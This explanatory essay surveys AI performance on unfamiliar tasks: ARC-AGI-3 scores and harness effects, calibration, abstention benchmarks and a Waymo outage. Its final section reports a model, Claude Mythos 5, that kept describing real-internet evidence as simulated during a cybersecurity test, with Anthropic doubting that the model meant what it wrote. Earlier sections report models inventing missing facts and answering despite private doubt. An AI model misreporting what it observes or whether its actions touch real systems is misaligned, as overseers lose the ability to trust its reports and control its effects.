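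ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The designers tried to make each one unlike existing video games and unlike the others in the set. They judged two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide, things fall, and some things pursue goals. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public, 55 are for the foundation's own tests of models and 55 are for its contest.

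### Learning a game by playing it

In ls20, one of the public ARC-AGI-3 games, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours, with no instructions and no stated goal. The ARC-AGI-3 games are controlled with up to five keys, an undo button and clicks on the grid, and nothing changes until the player acts.

*ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) describes what a player had to discover in an early version. Pressing keys shows which shape the player controls. A row of small purple dots gets shorter with each step, so it must show how much energy is left. Moving onto certain objects changes a symbol that the player carries. To win the level, the player has to reach a target square before the energy runs out, carrying a symbol that matches the target's colour, shape and rotation. On harder levels, the player also has to plan a route that makes the right changes without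 wasting steps.

When Sawtell-Rickson tried to write a program to play the game, he noticed how much of it he understood automatically. He knew at once that the purple dots counted steps and would stay in the same place on the screen. People who have played other games can draw on that experience, even in a game built to be new. When he tried ChatGPT in July 2025, it made sensible guesses about the objects in a picture of the game, but after one move it described changes that hadn't happened and missed some that had.

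The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people playing for the first time. A system that needs no more than the human baseline gets full marks for a level, and one that needs more loses marks with the square of the ratio:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

If the baseline is 20 actions and a model takes 40, the model scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores nothing. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

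The foundation chose games that people could solve, most of them within a few minutes. But to get full marks, a player must solve them in as few actions as the baseline. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, The Decoder reports. OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48%, the score a player would get by taking 44% more actions than the baseline on every level.

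### From below 1% to 100%

No leading model scored even 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for it. The difference between those two scores came mainly from the harness, the software around a model that handles its memory, tools and repeated calls.

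The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The other harness, which the foundation calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. In the adapter run at maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 98.6% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game. Astra seems to have used its own experiments to build small causal models like those in Richens and Everitt's theorem.

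Other companies' models soon caught up. ARC Prize lists November scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize doesn't name the harness in its list, but the scores for the OpenAI and Google models match adapter results published elsewhere. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% on the standard harness, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon at 49.8%.

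Most smaller models are still close to zero, including some that are good at the older puzzles:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | ARC-AGI-3 (games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |

A system that is good at inferring rules from examples evidently isn't always good at finding them by experiment. If the smaller models ran in the standard harness, lost memory may explain part of their low scores.

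### How much of the gap was lost memory?

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled its developers, since the model had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the score to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still read a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part, and Sol lost its early observations.

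OpenAI reran the public games with the settings it uses in its own products, which keep the model's reasoning and summarize old text instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The change closed 72% of the gap between Sol and the average human tester, by OpenAI's estimate of the human score, but only 29% of the gap to full marks. Memory therefore accounted for a large part of Sol's low score, but not all of it.

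OpenAI had an interest in finding fault with the harness, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra showed an even larger effect. The foundation ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
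| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Effort level changed the score by as much as 45 points in the standard harness, but by about 3 with the adapter. More thinking helps a model that has to reinterpret the game every turn, but matters less when the model can mostly reuse its earlier conclusions. With reasoning set to none, Astra with the adapter still scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness.

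That bottom row also suggests that preserving the model's reasoning explains only part of the gain. A model with its reasoning switched off should have little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still added 61 points. The adapter probably also helped by keeping a better record of the game. Oddly, no reasoning beat low reasoning in the standard harness. One guess is that a model that can't think privately puts more of its thinking into notes, which that harness keeps.

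Remembering also saved money. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that when both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort level, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or roughly $340 per game.

TNW also points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness as Sol, without the adapter, Astra scored 62.7%, so the newer model was still far better.

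### Is it fair to help the model remember?

ARC Prize used one simple harness for every model so that differences in score would reflect the models. But the adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and no one would test their ability to learn a game by erasing that memory after every move. Firestone's distinction between performance and competence applies because Sol's official score partly reflected a condition of the test.

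Some harnesses give a model much more than memory. After OpenAI's July experiment, The Decoder reported Chollet's view that general-purpose settings are fair but a harness built for the benchmark is not, because its engineers may have done some of the adapting. With one hand-made harness, a model scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The combination was brittle, even though its score on the first game looked close to human. Nvidia's harness, by contrast, took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. The adapter is closer to the general-purpose kind, because any developer can turn on the features it uses. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

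The yearly ARC Prize contest allows harnesses and training methods made for the test. In the results released on 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 part with 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, the first to do so. Chen's system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%, and Chen came second, 1.4 points behind. The $700,000 grand prize for the ARC-AGI-3 games remains unclaimed, Faisal reports.

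Tufa Labs's entry at an earlier stage of the contest ran a fairly small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, which played partly by writing code. ARC Prize reports that the team credited its gains to better underlying models and the use of images, not to hand-built tools. Contest entries and commercial models were scored on different sets of games, so their scores can't be compared directly. But the contest scores show that a system can learn many unfamiliar games without being among the largest.

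### New games, or new examples of a familiar kind?

Private games stop a model from memorising solutions, but developers can still train it on thousands of similar games. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by a much smaller margin and statistically tied with two other models. It wrote out the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

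Ning says this pattern fits training on similar games, though it can't show what data Anthropic used. Results on individual games are also weak evidence. The models that later scored close to 100% also came out after the format was public, so they may have trained on similar games too. If they trained on many, their success would fit the evidence from CLIP, which handled new drawings because it had trained on other drawings. People's experience with games helps them in the same way. This kind of robustness is useful, but it may not extend to situations unlike games.

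Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues took a more pessimistic view in a 2026 paper. They wrote that a language model playing a game it has never met will almost certainly fail. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* sets out their reasons. Programs that are superhuman at one game can break down after small changes to its design, as KataGo's trouble with rings would suggest. Designers also tailor games to human abilities and common sense, and players bring years of experience with objects. One program that learned by curiosity needed about four million key presses, or 37 hours of play, to finish a game, while people usually understand a new game's mechanics within ten hours. (Understanding a game is easier than finishing it, so that comparison flatters people.)

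The prediction that language models will almost certainly fail at new games no longer holds for all models and all new games. GPT-6 Astra and its successors learned dozens of games they hadn't trained on and scored almost perfectly. OpenAI also cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. This is weaker evidence because the game is a sequel, and the model may have known a lot about the original.

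Togelius and colleagues propose a larger challenge that remains unmet. A system should be able to play and win any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's app store, without training on them and in about the time a person would need. ARC-AGI-3 games are short and advance only when the player moves, while many commercial games run in real time, take dozens of hours and let players choose their own goals. ARC Prize also says its games have fixed rules and goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

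### Open-ended work

Paid work is often open-ended in this sense, because the worker has to decide what a good result looks like. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

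Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

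These shortfalls don't by themselves show brittleness, because neither test compares a familiar version of a job with an unfamiliar one. Ordinary small errors can also add up to a low success rate. Suppose a freelance project has 20 requirements, a client rejects the work if it misses any of them, and errors are independent. An agent that meets each requirement 83% of the time would succeed on about 2.5% of projects, while one that meets each requirement 96% of the time would succeed on about 44%. The rise over the past year could therefore come from improvement on every part of the work, with no change in how well the models handle novelty.

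The weaknesses Epoch AI describes look more like missing skills than trouble with new situations, since choosing the key findings is a normal part of research. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests why such skills might lag. Reasoning models do best where their training covers the necessary knowledge and software can check answers exactly, as in mathematics and programming. No program can check exactly whether a report emphasises the right finding, so that skill is harder to reward in training.

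One of Epoch AI's results resembles a failure to transfer. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on its index of many benchmarks, but they were 17 points apart on its staff tasks. Similarly, D'Amour and colleagues' networks performed alike on ordinary photographs but differently on pixelated ones. In both cases, the ordinary tests did not measure something that mattered in use.

Researchers could help separate the two explanations by changing the working conditions while keeping the job the same. For instance, they could have a model write several drafts and use the best one instead of the first. If that draft met the standard, the model had the skill but wasn't using it, much as Sol could play better once it kept its reasoning. This might not work if the model picked the best draft itself, because Epoch AI also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

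## Do systems notice when they are out of their depth?

A driver who meets something strange on the road can slow down, ask somebody or turn back. To do the same, a machine needs a signal that the input is unusual and a policy for acting on that signal. The Waymo on the flooded road detected the water, but its policy let it keep going. Current language models often fail in a similar way, by detecting that a question has no answer and answering it anyway.

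### Two ways to detect an unfamiliar input

The easiest way to detect an unfamiliar input is to check the classifier's confidence. The network gives each class a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. If the highest probability is below a threshold, such as 70%, the system treats the input as unfamiliar.

With two classes, the top probability depends only on d, the winning class's lead in score:

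top probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

When a network chooses between two classes, a lead of 0.5 in score gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 62%, and a lead of 5 gives it 99.3%. These probabilities cover only the classes the network was trained on, so a bird classifier that receives a photograph of a bicycle has to divide 100% between "waterbird" and "landbird". If "waterbird" leads by 5, the classifier assigns it a probability of 99.3%.

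The second method measures how far an input is from the training examples. Before it chooses a label, a network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation. Developers run the training pictures through the network and record the average list for each class and how widely the lists vary around it. The software then measures a new picture's distance from the nearest class average, relative to that variation, and flags the picture if the distance is greater than for almost all the training pictures. The bicycle may be far from both kinds of bird, even if the classifier gives its label a high confidence score.

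Both methods can miss an input that looks familiar but isn't, because they rely on what the network has learned to represent. The invented bird classifier uses only the background. If its confidence matches its accuracy in training, it is 95% confident about every picture. After the background cue reverses, it is still 95% confident but right only 5% of the time. Measuring distance doesn't help either, because the classifier represents a waterbird on land the same way as a landbird on land.

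A classifier that weighed both background and shape would do better. Its confidence would fall to 68% when the two cues disagreed, so a 70% threshold would flag 86% of the pictures after the reversal. But the classifier would still be 99.4% confident about the 9.5% of pictures in which both cues are wrong. The threshold would also flag 14% of ordinary pictures, which somebody would have to check.

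### Confidence after a shift

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues measured this gap for image classifiers under 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths, and tested several corrections. Temperature scaling divides all of a network's scores by one number, which developers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on ordinary pictures. Dividing by 2, for example, turns a lead of 5 into 2.5 and lowers confidence from 99.3% to 92%. An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks with different random starting points.

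| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | CIFAR-10, median distortion | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median distortion | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7 points | 28.8 points | 10.2 points | 16.4 points |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 points | 18.0 points | 7.2 points | 12.9 points |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 points | 11.0 points | 3.2 points | 5.3 points |

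Calibration got worse with every method as the distortions got stronger. Temperature scaling helped less under strong distortion because it applies the same correction to every picture, however distorted. Ensembles did best, probably because separately trained networks disagree more about altered pictures, which lowers their average confidence. D'Amour and colleagues found this greater disagreement among their 50 copies of ResNet-50. Running ten networks takes about ten times as much computation as running one, though five gave most of the benefit.

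Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right. Any answer about a sequence from one of the other classes is wrong, so this figure depends partly on how many such sequences were in the mixture.

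Newer language models have the same problem. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that language models were overconfident on shifted data and that temperature scaling only partly corrected this. *CALIBER* (2026) trained reasoning models, far smaller than the leading ones, to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. This improved their calibration on unfamiliar sets of questions but did not make it perfect.

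### People misjudge themselves too

Psychologists found in the 1970s that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reviews that research and reports the same pattern in 11 language models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they gave themselves a 34% chance of being right, but the true chance was about 10%.

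The pattern may occur without vanity in people or anything like it in machines. Suppose a person's confidence tracks difficulty only loosely, falling from 85% on easy questions to 70% on hard ones, while their accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. That person is 5 points underconfident on the easy questions and 20 points overconfident on the hard ones.

The five reasoning models in the study had an average calibration gap of about 4 points on the age questions, compared with 15 for the other six models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions. Two were better calibrated than the human tester, while several did worse than a baseline that guessed at random but stated its confidence accurately. One tester is a weak standard for people in general, but these results give little reason to think that people are much better than the best models at judging whether an answer is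 right.

### Declining to answer

A question can also be impossible to answer as asked. If an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, the system should ask for the dog's weight. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should decline to answer. They made some of these by deleting the facts needed to solve a mathematics or science problem. Asking for more information, pointing out a false assumption and admitting uncertainty all counted as declining.

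Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at abstaining when they should. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, and found that reasoning training reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the training improved accuracy. The reasoning models often invented the missing fact. They also gave definite answers after expressing doubt in their written steps, so at least some of the time they produced signs of uncertainty that didn't lead them to abstain.

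Later work supports this reading. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often don't tell the user when it isn't. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six newer pairs of models and again found a larger gap between answering and abstaining in the reasoning versions, even though those versions detected missing information early. A model can follow a policy for when to decline if it has one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B declined to answer more often when its confidence was lower or when its instructions demanded more certainty.

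*TIAR* (2026) gives AbstentionBench results for three leading models of late 2025. The table shows how often they declined when they should have.

| Reason to decline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| The question is ambiguous | 100% | 84% | 96% |
| The answer may have changed since training | 73% | 36% | 20% |
| The problem lacks a necessary fact | 62% | 68% | 62% |
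| The question assumes something false | 56% | 59% | 67% |
| The answer is a matter of opinion | 86% | 93% | 100% |

The models did well on questions that sound unanswerable and worse on those that look ordinary, such as a school problem with one number missing. The samples were small (the figures in the last row are consistent with a set of 14 questions), so differences of a few points between models mean little.

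Models that often decline to answer don't necessarily decline the right questions. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight current models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with the option to abstain. They then replaced the right answer with a wrong one. With the right answer present, abstention ranged from 0% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 63% for OpenAI's Astra. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and by about 11 for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A model that couldn't answer the original question can't detect that the right answer is missing, so the small increase partly reflects ignorance of Arctic science. But such a model should abstain both times, and Terra almost never did.

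Robots have the same difficulty with instructions. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading models on planning tasks for a robot. The models declined the task 41% of the time when the object they needed was missing, but only 3% of the time when the instruction could have meant more than one object. More reasoning effort made GPT-5.4 decline less often.

Training a model to abstain can teach it a shortcut. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) trained models to decline questions that they couldn't answer from pictures of a room. The models scored well, but their scores barely changed when the researchers removed the pictures. The models had learned which wordings usually went with unanswerable questions.

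### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame part of the problem on how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right is then worth 0.2 points on average, and silence is worth nothing. If a wrong answer costs one point, the same guess is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, so silence is better. In general, if a wrong answer costs k points, a guess with probability p of being right is worth answering only if:

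p − (1 − p) × k > 0, or p > k / (1 + k)

| Cost of a wrong answer | Guessing pays above | Value of a 20% guess | Value of a 60% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.0 | −3.0 |

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose adding a penalty for wrong answers to existing tests and stating it in the instructions, so that a model can adjust how cautious it is.

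*AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge, already subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* show how much the scoring matters. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54. The published rates imply roughly these results per 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
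|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 |

Fable answers more questions correctly, but Carbon is the better choice when a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Both score higher than the models on Artificial Analysis's earlier leaderboard, where the best net score was 33. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy.

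A developer who wants high scores has a reason to reward guessing, but this doesn't prove that such rewards are why models guess. Training experiments offer some support for that explanation. *TIAR* trained a small open model with one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for abstaining, adjusted for the question's difficulty. The trained model came close to the three much larger models at deciding when to abstain, though it could answer fewer questions correctly. A penalty for wrong answers won't fix everything, because a model can have high confidence in its answer to an unanswerable question. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that detecting wrong answers and detecting unanswerable questions require different signals.

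### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

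Each car did roughly what a cautious beginner would do, but the policy depended on few cars needing help at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's staff can answer 50 requests a minute and usually receive 10. If a power cut raises requests to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 10 every minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach the front. Stalled cars can also block others, so staff may need to move them in a particular order. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that this is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

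Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over. It has since begun giving them information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. That should shorten the queue for human checks, but it also means fewer checks on a car that has misjudged a junction. Human checks can fail too, as when a remote assistant in Austin wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals.

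### Mistaking the internet for a simulation

A system can also explain away a strong signal. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines tests in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the setup mistakenly connected them to the real internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, saw a great deal of evidence of this but kept describing what it found as simulated.

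Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence by itself to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as real during the test. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because only the copies were asked whether the evidence was real. But Anthropic also replayed the test, paused it at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Early on, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. Later the figure fell to about 15%, although the evidence had kept growing.

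It was reasonable for the model to start by treating the testers' account as probably true. Suppose it began with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, then found ten independent clues, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Together, the clues multiply the odds of the real internet by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, making it about ten times as likely as a simulation. If the model instead weighs each clue separately against the original 99 to 1 and then discards it, its conclusion never changes.

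This account assumes that the model meant what it wrote. Anthropic accepted that in its first report in July but now doubts it, partly because the model contradicted itself when questioned. Another Claude model did try to check whether the internet was real, but it wrongly concluded that it was using a complete replica and only later realised its mistake.

Anthropic had never before run a cybersecurity test that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world. It has since tested its models for this kind of biased reasoning and found the lowest rates in two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.
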